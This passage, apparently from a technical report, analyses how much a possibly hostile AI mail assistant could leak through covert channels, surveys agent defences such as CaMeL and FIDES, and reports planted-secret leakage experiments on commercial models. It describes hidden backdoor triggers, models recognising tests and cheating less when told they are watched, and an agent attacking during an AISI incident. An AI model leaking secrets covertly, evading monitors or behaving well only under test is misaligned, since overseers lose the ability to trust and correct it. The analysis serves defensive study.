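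Differential privacy is a standard way to specify how much noise is enough. By the usual definition, a randomised procedure is ε-differentially private if changing one person's data changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^ε (Alvim, Andrés and colleagues, 2011, *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*). A smaller ε means more privacy.

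To turn this into a limit in bits, suppose that the guarantee covers the whole secret. Then for every output y and any two values x and x′ of the secret,

p(y|x) ≤ e^ε × p(y|x′).

Pick any one value x₀. The largest entry in each column of the table is at most e^ε × p(y|x₀), and the probabilities p(y|x₀) add up to 1 over all the columns. Therefore

capacity = log₂ Σ max p(y|x) ≤ log₂ e^ε ≈ 1.44 ε bits.

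With ε = 1, an observer's chance of guessing the identity number rises by a factor of at most 2.72. The result depends on these conditions:

- The inequality holds for every pair of values of the whole secret. If ε = 1 protects only one item at a time, all 40 items could differ at once, and the limit for the mailbox is 40 times as large, or 57.7 bits.
- ε covers everything the observer sees. With ε = 0.1 for each message, 200 messages use up 20, which allows 28.9 bits.
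- The software draws fresh noise that the model can't predict, and the model can't look at the result and try again.
- The guarantee has no exceptions. Some versions of differential privacy permit a small probability of failure, and these need a separate calculation.

When a hostile model produces the output, the noise must satisfy the inequality for every pair of outputs the model could submit. The inequality then holds for every rule the model might follow.

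The figure of 1.44 ε overstates the maximum leakage for small secrets. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) derives a tighter limit for a database of u people, each with one of v values. If each person's value is protected at privacy level ε and all possible databases are equally likely beforehand, the chance of guessing the whole database correctly is at most (e^ε ÷ (v − 1 + e^ε))ᵘ. For one yes/no fact and ε = 1, this limit is 73.1%, which corresponds to a leakage of 0.55 bits instead of 1.44.

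Differential privacy also protects in a way that a low capacity doesn't. Alvim (2011), in *Differential Privacy*, shows that differential privacy limits min-entropy leakage, but that a limit on leakage doesn't guarantee differential privacy. The earlier 0.38-bit channel wasn't differentially private, because a long reply proved that the employee had the condition. According to *Beyond Epsilon* (2026), ε limits what the worst single output can reveal, as well as the average. With ε = 1, no output could raise the probability of a condition from 10% to more than 23%.

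However, for the five filing outcomes, noise at ε = 1 leaves the model's choice unchanged only 40% of the time. Noise therefore seems a poor remedy for a hostile model in most offices, since it has to hide the difference between any two choices the model might make, even when one of them is correct.

### What existing systems restrict

Most systems that restrict agents in these ways were designed to protect an honest model from prompt injection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six patterns. The last column of the table lists what a hostile model could still do under each.

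| Pattern | What it restricts | What a hostile model could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a list of actions and never sees their results | The choice, which can't depend on data the model hasn't read |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside data | The contents of each action, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer | One bit per document, if the answer is yes or no |
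| Dual LLM | The model that calls tools never reads untrusted data | Text from the second model, which does read it |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes its plan as a program | Text, and any step that depends on the data |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes text that the next step doesn't need | Whatever remains in the context |

Their case study of an email assistant shows the limits of the patterns. A fixed plan prevents an incoming email from adding new actions, but the text of a permitted reply can still carry sensitive data, possibly in a form that a careful user would miss. The patterns also assume that the model makes the plan honestly. A model with tampered weights could plan to send the mailbox to a stranger, so the software needs its own rules about who may receive what.

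CaMeL and FIDES add such rules. CaMeL combines a program written in advance with the dual-LLM pattern. *SPA* (2026) explains that CaMeL records each value's origin and who may receive it, then checks that record against a policy for each tool. FIDES, the system in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, labels everything in the context and can store tool results in variables that the main model passes on without reading. If the main model needs a fact from a variable, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format. FIDES ranks these formats by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers to choices from a fixed list to text, so a policy can allow a one-bit answer but block a sentence.

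Because ordinary code applies the labels, a hostile model that had read the identity number still couldn't openly email it to a stranger. However, FIDES is designed for a trusted model and guarantees only explicit secrecy. This covers data that the agent passes on directly, but not what an observer infers from which tools the agent calls, the order of the calls, their timing, or packet length. The designers considered a stronger guarantee, but it would have forbidden almost every visible action after the agent had read something secret. An analyst can calculate how much could still leak. For example, if an outsider sees ten calls, each to one of six tools, the choice of tools can convey at most about 26 bits.

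*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL's tracking. First, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it, so an unchanged variable can reveal the result of a secret test. Second, whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on the secret and so reveal one bit of it, but the loop that starts the next attempt runs outside the tracked part of the system. By repeating attempts, an attacker can extract the whole secret one bit at a time. To bound this leak, the software would have to cap the number of attempts and the analyst would have to count them.

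Garby and colleagues built a small programming language for agents, with a computer-checked proof that labels follow every value. Their theorem shows that even a fully compromised model can't write a program that gets secrets past the checks. The developer must still label the data correctly and put a check at every exit. The theorem also doesn't cover whether a program finishes, which can reveal one bit per run, much like the assistant's option of leaving a message unfiled.

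A September 2026 system called FlowSeal looks similar but sets no upper bound, in bits, on what a hostile agent could leak. The system, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026), puts a program between the agent and its tools. The program labels private records and intercepts every attempt to write or share. Across the paper's tests, 0% to 3.3% of sensitive items leaked. These are good results against the threat the system was designed to stop, which is outsiders tricking an honest agent. But when labelled data might be going to an unknown recipient, another language model decides whether the text is safe, and the confidentiality theorem doesn't cover that model's mistakes. A hostile agent could therefore leak data by writing in a code that the checking model doesn't recognise.

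### What the restrictions cost

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents do everyday tasks, such as banking and email, while attackers plant instructions in the data. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The unrestricted figure for FIDES comes from a basic agent without FIDES's protections, while the figure for CaMeL comes from CaMeL itself with policy checks off.

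| System | Tasks and model | Unrestricted | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Workspace, GPT-4o | 75.0% | 59.0% |
| FIDES | Travel, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 41.0% |
| FIDES | Banking, GPT-4o | 98.8% | 52.5% |
| FIDES | Slack, GPT-4o | 93.3% | 47.6% |
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| CaMeL | Banking, MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 37.5% |

The CaMeL figures come from reruns by Garby and colleagues with 16 tasks and three attempts at each, so they are uncertain by more than 20 percentage points either way. GPT-4o is an old model, and a better one recovers some of the loss. FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

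Better models won't recover all of it, because some tasks require what the policy forbids. Several banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and do what it says. Garby and colleagues let their agent approve such steps when it writes its program, before it sees any outside data. With its checks on, the agent completed 64.6% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model. The approvals relax the rules about whom to trust, but not the rules about secrecy.

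Much of the remaining loss seems to come from what happens after a block. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that helps an agent find a permitted way to finish. Under one test profile, it completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for one version of FIDES. But if an outsider can see the result, every alternative the agent can choose after a block adds an outcome to the worst-case count.

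Besides causing tasks to fail, defenses can require more time, tokens and human approvals. *Flowsh* increased running time by 25% to 34% and the number of tokens by 24% to 55%. *SPIDES* (2026), a system for agents that use web browsers, measures how many tasks an agent can finish with a given number of human approvals. Its test assumes a user who can always tell a safe request from an unsafe one. An office that assumes a hostile model can't rely on this, because a request that looks harmless may still carry a message. Approvals therefore don't lower the upper bound.

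FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% completed by the best of the other defences in the comparison. It avoids most of the loss in task completion by letting through any free text that passes its checker, which is also why it has no worst-case limit on leakage.

### Are the bounds too loose to use?

A limit of 8,300 bits for a reply that normally leaks nothing makes the method look flawed, especially since analysts get much tighter limits for ordinary programs. *What's the Over/Under?* (Sweet, Calderón Trilla and colleagues, 2018) describes how to calculate, before a database answers a query, how much the answer would reveal. In one example, a query asks whether a ship is within a certain distance of a point. If the answer is yes, 41 positions remain possible, so an observer has a 2.4% chance of guessing the right one. The paper's method never underestimates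 this risk, and the software can refuse any query that would raise it too far.

This precision depends on knowing the program, but a fully compromised model could be running any program. A smaller maximum would require a narrower interface or some trust in the model.

The complaint is fair for free text. An office that has calculated 8,300 bits per reply should write "no useful limit" in its report, because readers could take the exact number to mean that the channel is controlled. For the other channels, the calculation changes what the office would build. It shows that fixing the filing time removes more than five bits per message, and that using a separate sorting model removes all of the contractor's access to the 40 items.

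The software could also keep some free text by giving the model that writes a reply only the incoming message and earlier correspondence with the same person. If that correspondence contains nothing that must be kept from that person, the model can write at any length without risking a leak of the 40 items. Replies that require a search of the whole mailbox would still need a standard letter, a human author, or a decision to trust the model.

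## Why a clean test record says little about a hostile model

An office that trusts a model to write freely will want to test it first. Suppose it runs the assistant on 10,000 messages and finds no leak. The usual reasoning from there has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The model leaked nothing in 10,000 test messages.
2. A model that leaks nothing in 10,000 messages will rarely leak in further messages that it treats the same way.
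3. The model treats real messages the same way as test messages.
4. Therefore, the model will rarely leak in real use.

Premise 1 is an observation, provided the tester would have recognised a leak. Premise 2 is ordinary statistics, which can put a figure on "rarely". The argument fails at premise 3, which is usually reasonable enough to leave unstated when the model is honest. A fully compromised model may follow any rule the software permits, including a rule to behave well whenever a test is likely. A model that follows this rule passes 10,000 tests as easily as ten.

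### A trigger that the tests never meet

A hostile model can pass a test without recognising it. Suppose the model leaks only when a message contains a trigger that appears in one message in a million. The chance that 10,000 random messages all lack the trigger is (1 − 1/1,000,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. An honest model would always produce a clean record, so a clean record barely helps to distinguish the two. If the odds that the model was hostile in this way were 1 to 100 before the test, a clean record lowers them only to 0.99 to 100. Even a million random messages would miss the trigger about 37% of the time.

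The attacker knows the trigger and can email it to the office on the first morning, even though at 200 messages a day it would turn up by chance only about once in 14 years.

Triggers can also be much harder to search for than a rare phrase. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists the content of a retrieved document, a particular set of tools or permissions, and a state that builds up over several turns of conversation. There are too many combinations to test them all, and some exist only in the finished system. A model tested in a chat window might never be given the mailbox tool that would trigger it. Matsuoka concludes that testing a model in a chat interface cannot certify how it behaves inside different software.

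For some models, no feasible amount of testing could rule out a hidden trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier can give it one that nobody else can detect.

### Models that recognise tests

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. In one exercise before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), which takes the figure from UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind the UK AISI post, concludes that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening, some faster than expected.

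The 96% figure is a good reason not to take premise 3 for granted with this model, but it doesn't show that the model leaks secrets when it thinks nobody is checking. A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing that it is. The rate in real use matters too, because a model that considered this just as often during real work would have no way to save its good behaviour for tests.

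In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2, an older model, labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, compared with almost 100% of traditional tests, which are made up mostly of artificial examples. A hostile model with this ability could behave well in nearly every traditional test and give up only about one in twenty of its chances to leak in real conversations.

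A model that never mentions tests may still recognise them. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) examined separately whether models bring up testing unprompted and whether they can tell a test from real use. The models could tell the difference, although one brought up testing less often than another.

Recognising a test matters only if the model then behaves differently. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this distinction and complains that Anthropic published little about the size or direction of any change in Mythos 5.2's behaviour. Anthropic did report that 43% of Mythos 5.2 audit transcripts scored 6 or more out of 10 for test awareness, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. On Anthropic's scale, such a score means that readings of the model's internal state connect the awareness to a concrete choice. The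 score does not show whether that choice was better or worse than the one the model would otherwise have made.

One small experiment did measure a change in conduct. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large for a one-sentence change.

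The nearest evidence on leakage is the result from Bhardwaj and colleagues, whose small model leaked less after a warning about an audit. Test awareness already makes results harder to interpret in evaluations of other behaviour. OpenAI, in work with Apollo Research, acknowledges that test awareness has influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. UK AISI found no spontaneous attempts by Claude Mythos Preview or Opus 4.7 to sabotage safety research, but couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

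### Why watching every message isn't enough

Pandey and colleagues prove that even an auditor who reads every message the assistant sends generally can't determine how much is leaking, because he doesn't see the private information behind each message. The office would therefore still have this problem if it monitored the assistant's real work instead of relying on tests, although it would no longer matter whether the model can recognise a test.

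Suppose someone tosses a coin behind a screen and then calls out "heads" or "tails". An auditor hears a million calls, half of them heads. If the caller always reports the hidden coin correctly, each call leaks one bit. If he reports a second, unrelated coin, the calls leak nothing. If he reports the hidden coin correctly 90% of the time, each call leaks 0.53 bits. The calls sound the same in all three cases, so hearing another million wouldn't help the auditor tell which case is true.

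Statisticians call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data would fit several different answers. The auditor in the proof knows the exact probability of every message and every secret, how an honest sender would behave, and which attacks to suspect. Few real auditors could know this much. Even so, the leakage from one message can be anything from zero to a maximum that depends on the message and secret probabilities. Those probabilities determine the leakage only if the secret or the message never varies. Checking that the assistant does its job correctly doesn't generally help either, if correct work leaves some freedom in what to write.

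The maximum helps the auditor somewhat. If two thirds of the calls are heads, a call can leak at most 0.46 bits about a fair coin. However, unlike limits from counting outputs, these maximums can't simply be added across calls. A caller who sees two tosses before making either call can leak up to 1.39 bits over the pair, about three times the maximum for one call, while the auditor hears exactly the pattern he expects. The office assistant is in a similar position because it can read the whole mailbox before it writes anything.

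To settle the question, the auditor needs to see the coin as well as hear the call. Seeing one toss along with its call lets him tell the leaking caller from the harmless one 75% of the time, if both are equally likely to begin with. Calls based on an unrelated coin would match ten tosses in a row with a probability of 1 in 1,024. Pandey and colleagues show that the exact joint distribution of secrets and messages determines how much leaks to anyone who sees only the messages. It doesn't determine what a recipient learns if he shares a secret key with the sender, since he may be able to read messages that look unrelated to the secrets.

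Paired records are also of little use when the secret stays the same. The office could match a year of replies with the employee's identity number, but because that number never changes, the records would not show what the assistant would have written if it were different. A tester can avoid this problem by giving the assistant a new invented secret each time, but the model may recognise that as a test.

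### What could restore the inference

One option is to assume a weaker attacker. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker who can plant a trigger only by labelling which training examples should set off the bad behaviour. The model then has to learn the trigger rule from those labels. A defender with enough labelled examples can recover the rule by running the same training, so a rule that is easy to install this way cannot be hard to recover. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

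This result excludes attackers who edit the model's weights directly or tamper with the randomness used in training, so it doesn't contradict the 2022 result. The defender also needs full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including examples of the trigger. An office that rents a model from a supplier doesn't have that access, and even a defender who does may find no examples of the trigger until after an incident.

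Another option is to make the tests look like ordinary work. OpenAI takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer, and has the new model write its own. GPT-5.2 labelled these replayed conversations as tests 5.1% of the time, and real ones 5.4% of the time. Similar averages don't prove that a model can't tell the two apart, especially a hostile model that would hide the ability, but labelling 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests is much better than labelling nearly all of them.

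The office could mix such checks into its live mail. Suppose one message in ten is a check that the model can't distinguish from the rest, and the office handles 6,000 messages a month, so 600 are checks. If a leak in a check is always recognised as one, the results depend on how often the model leaks:

| What the model does in a month | Chance that no check catches it |
|---|---|
| Leaks at random in 1 message in 50 | Less than 0.001% |
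| Leaks at random in 1 message in 1,000 | 55% |
| Leaks once, in a random message | 90% |
| Leaks only on a trigger that no check contains | 100% |

Live checks are therefore good at catching frequent leaks, but they protect the identity number poorly because a hostile model has to send it only once.

The third approach is to test the surrounding software without the model. As when checking the list of channels, an engineer replaces the model with a simple program, in this case a scripted sender that tries to send known values through a channel. A second program receives exactly what the observer would see and tries to recover those values. If the software receives only the output, it can't treat the script differently from a model, so a hostile model could send anything the script manages to send.

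By the earlier calculation, the contractor's view of the folders lets him recover a random nine-digit number after 12 messages at most 24% of the time. The engineer can test this by having the script send 1,000 such numbers, using 12 messages for each. If the receiving program recovers about 240, the script is close to the calculated limit. If it recovers 400, the calculation has missed a channel. The script should also vary when it submits each choice, because the office relies on a fixed one-minute delay to hide the submission time.

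A scripted sender tries only what the engineer thought of, so it can disprove a calculated upper bound but not prove it. The test also has to use the same software, settings and permissions as the live system. Matsuoka makes the same point about agents generally, analysing the model together with everything around it.

### What behavioural tests are still good for

Most leaks from a mail assistant will probably come from mistakes, not from a model hiding its intentions. For mistakes, premise 3 is reasonable if the test messages resemble real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues replayed conversations to forecast how often new models would misbehave after release, then checked the forecasts against real use. When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction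 right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts.

Half of the forecast rates were within a factor of about 1.5 of the real ones. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and it was for how often the model used a web browser as a calculator and presented this as a search. With forecasts this accurate, an office could estimate how many careless replies to expect. But OpenAI warns that the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, which is about 1,000 days of the office's mail, and still recommends adversarial testing for rare and serious failures.

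Tests of outside attacks are useful for a similar reason. A stranger who emails the office usually had no part in training its model, and the model has no reason to hide anything before it reads his message. The tester can send her own hostile messages and count how often they work. A high success rate is a good reason to choose a different model, but a low one doesn't guarantee that the model will resist a real attacker, who may write better messages.

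A leak during a test is also much stronger evidence than the absence of one, because it shows that the model can leak under those conditions, even if it seemed to think they were simulated. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied one of the agents behind the July incident at AISI. In replications, Claude Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

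## Running leakage experiments with planted secrets

A tester can also measure how large a leak is. She puts planted secrets, which are made-up values she knows, into the model's context and records what an observer would see. A program called a decoder then guesses the secrets from that record. If the decoder does better than chance, that shows information leaked, and its success rate gives a lower bound on how much.

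### Why a good guess proves a lower bound

Min-entropy leakage depends on the observer's best chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output. No decoder can do better than that. So if a decoder is right with probability s, and the best blind guess is right with probability V(X),

min-entropy leakage ≥ log₂(s ÷ V(X)).

A blind guess at the random four-digit alarm PIN is right 0.01% of the time, so a decoder that finds the PIN in only 5% of runs proves a leakage of 9 bits. The true leakage may be higher, because a better decoder might find the PIN more often. If a decoder does no better than chance, the PIN may still have leaked in a form the decoder can't read.

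Many decoders give every candidate a probability instead of naming one. Let q be the probability that the decoder gave to the true secret in a run. The average of log₂(1/q) over all runs is the decoder's cross-entropy, and

mutual information ≥ H(X) − cross-entropy.

*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) describes this bound, and *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) includes a short proof. Cross-entropy equals the true remaining uncertainty, H(X|Y), plus a penalty for errors in the decoder's probabilities. The penalty is never negative, so cross-entropy can't understate the true uncertainty. The bound is exact only if the decoder's probabilities are correct.

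Suppose a decoder guesses a fifty-fifty medical fact correctly three times out of four. For the same guesses, the bound depends on the confidence the decoder reports. If it always reports 75%, the bound is 0.19 bits. If it always reports 55%, the bound falls to 0.07 bits. If it always reports 99%, its cross-entropy is 1.67 bits, more than the 1 bit the fact contains, and the bound is useless.

Both formulas use the decoder's true average performance, which a test can only estimate, so a careful report adds a confidence interval.

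### Planting secrets in the mailbox

To test how much of the identity number reaches recipients, the office could take these steps:

1. Draw a new random nine-digit number for each run, so that its entropy is known.
2. Put it wherever the real number appears in the mailbox, including any stored notes.
3. Give the assistant a fixed set of incoming messages and record everything the recipient could see.
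4. Divide the numbers into three groups, and train the decoder on the runs from one group.
5. Use another group to choose the decoder's settings, then score it once on the numbers that remain.
6. Repeat the procedure with controls in which the decoder should fail.

Planting the yes/no medical fact takes more care. The tester flips a coin for each run and, if it lands heads, adds the condition and the appointment emails that would come with it. If those mailboxes end up longer, the decoder may detect the length instead of the illness, so the other mailboxes need unrelated emails of about the same total size.

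In a no-secret control, the assistant runs without any identity number, and the tester assigns each run a random number afterwards. In a shuffled-label control, she shuffles which secret goes with which outputs and retrains the decoder. If the decoder beats chance in either control, the experiment has a fault, such as the same run appearing in both the training and test data.

Shuffling the labels doesn't catch every fault. Suppose the tester ran all the mailboxes with the condition on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, and the supplier updated the model overnight. The decoder could then succeed by telling the two days apart. Shuffling would also break the link between label and day, so the control wouldn't reveal the fault. Running the cases in random order avoids the problem.

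### Secrets recovered from eight commercial models

Fairoze and colleagues set up their main experiment as a guessing game. A challenger gives a model a random number and tells it to keep the number secret. An adversary sends harmless requests, reads the replies and guesses the number. He may practise beforehand on the same model with numbers of his own. He has to know how many digits the secret has.

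They played this game with eight models, using secrets of one, two, four and eight digits. For each model and secret length, they drew 1,000 secrets and collected ten replies per secret to each of 18 prompts, such as a request for 20 random numbers. They tried six kinds of decoder, four of them built on small language models, and scored them on a tenth of the secrets. Decoders trained on shuffled labels beat chance by at most 0.02. When the researchers asked for the secret directly, in 160 queries, no model disclosed it.

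A two-digit secret has 6.64 bits of entropy. The table gives lower bounds on leakage for five of the models, calculated by subtracting their published cross-entropies from 6.64.

| Model | Digits recovered | Cross-entropy | Lower bound on leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 0.54 bits | 6.10 bits |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 2.06 bits | 4.58 bits |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.5% | 2.94 bits | 3.70 bits |
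| GPT-5.4 | 99.5% | 3.09 bits | 3.55 bits |
| Grok 4 | 94.5% | 5.21 bits | 1.43 bits |

Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the two models that resisted leaking longer secrets, measured at 0.12 and 0.02 bits. They did leak one-digit secrets, which a decoder found 99% of the time with Grok 4.1 Fast and 37% with GPT-5.4 nano.

Each of these figures is the best result from many combinations of request, decoder and number of replies. Choosing the best of many results inflates scores that are close to chance, so the 0.02 bits may reflect no leakage, but this inflation can't explain scores close to 100%.

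A decoder recovered 82% of four-digit secrets from Claude Opus 4.6, which proves a min-entropy leakage of at least 13.0 bits out of 13.3. It chose each request based on the digits it had already guessed. Compared with using fixed requests, this raised recovery from 44% for Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered it from 44% to 23% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With eight-digit secrets, the best result was 41% of digits correct, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 10% by chance. Leading digits were the easiest to recover, and the decoder got the first digit right every time for that model.

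These experiments are affordable. At August 2026 list prices, collecting Claude Opus 4.6's replies for the two-digit test cost $134, and the four-digit test with adapted requests cost about $5,000.

An office assistant rarely has to write lists of random numbers, and in the two-digit test, replies to requests for stories, recipes or quizzes revealed almost nothing about the secret. Fairoze and colleagues therefore tested a one-digit secret on 178 requests from real users, deleting every digit from the replies before passing them to the decoders. With Claude Opus 4.6, a decoder that used only a numerical summary of each reply's meaning identified the secret 61.3% of the time. With GPT-5.4, the most accurate decoder used the length of the replies and was right 41.3% of the time. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, and decoders trained on shuffled labels did about that well. These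 results show that ordinary prose can leak a secret, at least one as small as a single digit.

The test on users' memories most closely resembles the case of the office's medical fact. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a random set of 15 facts about an invented user and asked it to write routine texts, such as a letter to a performance review committee. A decoder then judged whether a particular fact had been in the context. One letter openly mentioned the user's four days of leave for a court case. The decoder also detected that the context had included a fact about two books on adoption, although the letter never mentioned them.

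The decoder classified a fact as present 63.8% of the time when it was present and 31.9% of the time when it was absent. If presence and absence are equally likely, the decoder is right 66% of the time, which proves a leakage of 0.40 bits. All the facts came from a single user profile, so the figure could be quite different for other people. The decoder also detected only whether a given fact was present and did not recover unknown facts.

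### Perfect recovery with 2.06 bits of uncertainty left

The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 look contradictory because no uncertainty should remain if a decoder recovers every two-digit secret, yet the lowest cross-entropy was 2.06 bits.

Recovery depends only on whether the decoder's top candidate is right, while cross-entropy also depends on how confident the decoder was. A cross-entropy of 2.06 bits over two digits corresponds to a probability of about 49% for each correct digit. With the other 51% spread over nine wrong digits, the correct digit can still be the decoder's top candidate every time. The two figures may also come from different decoders, since each is the best result on its own measure. Any decoder that recovered everything had a cross-entropy of at least 2.06 bits.

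The 4.58 bits are therefore a valid lower bound but a loose one. The bound for Grok 4 is looser still. Fano's inequality, a standard result, limits the uncertainty that can remain at a given error rate e. For one digit the limit is

H(e) + e × log₂ 9,

where H(e) is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability e. With 5.5% of digits wrong, at most 0.48 bits remain per digit, or 0.96 for both. The leakage is then at least 5.7 bits, four times the 1.43 bits in the table.

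It also matters whether the decoder saw the test secrets in training. Only 100 two-digit numbers exist, so in 1,000 random draws each comes up about ten times. According to an appendix to the paper, all 63 different values in the two-digit test had also occurred in training. The test replies were new, but the decoder had been trained on other replies written under each of those secrets. It could learn what the lists look like when the secret is 47 without learning anything about secrets that weren't in its training data.

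The lower bound still holds because, as Fairoze and colleagues point out, a real adversary could also practise on all 100 values. But nobody can practise on a billion identity numbers, so we can't infer much about longer secrets from the 100% figure.

Scores dropped when the researchers kept whole values out of training, although part of the drop may come from differences in the set-up. On ten unseen two-digit values, a decoder got 43.3% of digits right for Claude Opus 4.6 and 70.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The four-digit result is better evidence that a decoder can learn a general rule, because the researchers split that data by value, so the 82% comes from secrets the decoder had not seen. But that result depends heavily on the conditions. In a further test with other numbers in the context, a decoder exactly recovered only 0.3% to 2.3% of unseen four-digit secrets for the same two models. Chance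 is 0.01%, so even 0.3% shows about 5 bits of leakage.

Keeping values out of training can also push scores below chance. In the test on unseen values, the decoder for GPT-5.4 nano got only about 5% of digits right. Fairoze and colleagues call this result "anti-informative", but it may come from the split. If the held-out values contain many 7s, the training data contain fewer, and a decoder with no leaked information to use will rarely guess 7. A shuffled-label control with the same split would show what score to expect from a model that leaks nothing.

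### How avoiding a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that the models leak because they try to obey. A model that must not reveal 47 avoids writing 47, and an observer can notice what is missing. They call this suppression and measure it as

1 − (how often the model writes the secret ÷ how often it would by chance).

A value of 1 means the model never writes the secret, and 0 means it writes the secret as often as it would by chance.

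Suppose a model never writes 47 but otherwise picks two-digit numbers evenly. After 200 numbers, about 13 other values would also be missing by chance. After 500, fewer than one other value would be missing on average, so the absence of 47 would stand out. Real models pick some numbers more often than others, so the decoder has to learn each model's usual pattern first.

Several results fit this account. The decoders could not recover other numbers in the context that no instruction protected. For Claude Opus 4.6, they recovered 64% of the secret's digits under a long confidentiality policy, compared with 5% under a one-line request for privacy. Models that suppressed more also tended to leak more (a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight), but most of that correlation comes from the gap between leaky and resistant models. Claude Opus 4.6 suppressed its secret less than GPT-5.4 did but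 leaked more.

The model must have done more than avoid the secret PIN. A list of 100 random four-digit numbers would contain any particular PIN only about 1% of the time, so its absence reveals almost nothing, yet the four-digit decoder found the first digit from about that much text. Perhaps the model changed how often it wrote numbers starting with that digit. Suppressing digits also doesn't easily explain what decoders recovered from prose with all the digits removed.

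### Scoring candidates with the model's own weights

An observer who has a copy of the model doesn't need to train a decoder. In the PIN experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues, he used the copy to score each candidate. For a list of T tokens, the score is

(1 ÷ T) × Σ log P(token | instructions with that PIN, earlier tokens),

summed over all tokens in the list. The observer adds the scores from all the lists he has and picks the PIN with the highest total.

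In the simplest test, Qwen3-8B wrote 50 lists under each of five conditions: four with different PINs and one with no password. From a single list, this method identified the right condition in 193 of 250 cases, or 77.2%, where chance is 20%. That shows a leakage of 1.95 bits out of a possible 2.32. In the control with numbers from 1 to 10, accuracy was exactly 20%.

Testing all 10,000 possible PINs was too slow, since scoring every candidate on 20 lists takes 200,000 passes through the model. The researchers instead used a search that kept about 300 promising candidates. They chose the search method and the number of lists using 12 development PINs, on which exact recovery was 8% with 10 lists, 50% with 20 and 42% with 30, a pattern that looks mostly like noise. They then fixed both choices and ran the test once on 50 new PINs. It recovered 24 of them exactly (48%), which proves a leakage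 of about 12.2 bits over roughly 20 lists. Reporting the 50% from the development PINs as the result would have been misleading, even though it happens to be close to the final figure.

Discarding lists with near-copies of the true PIN made the choice of lists depend on the secret. Even if a model ignored the PIN completely, an observer who knew about the filter could rule out every candidate that resembled a number in the surviving lists. A rough calculation suggests that this would eliminate more than half of the candidates after 20 lists, which would leak between one and two bits. That is far too little to explain 12 bits, and in the five-way test the filter slightly lowered accuracy. Applying the same filter to lists written without any PIN would be a good extra control.

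Some filter is still necessary. When the researchers asked for made-up software identifiers instead of plain lists, accuracy rose to 81.2%, but about 56% of those outputs contained the PIN itself.

The method works much less well on other models. With six PINs and a control, it identified the condition from a single list 68.6% of the time for Qwen3-8B, 59.1% for Phi-3.5-Mini and 44.3% for OLMo-2-7B (chance is 14.3%). In small trials of full recovery, it found one of six PINs for Phi-3.5-Mini and none for OLMo-2-7B. Scoring one model's lists with another model's weights was also less accurate, so an observer needs a copy of the model that produced the lists.

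Having the weights offers the tester something more valuable than a lower bound. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that an attack only shows that leakage is at least so much. If there are m equally likely secrets, few enough to list, and the tester can calculate the exact probability of each one given the output, then

mutual information = log₂ m − the average entropy of those probabilities.

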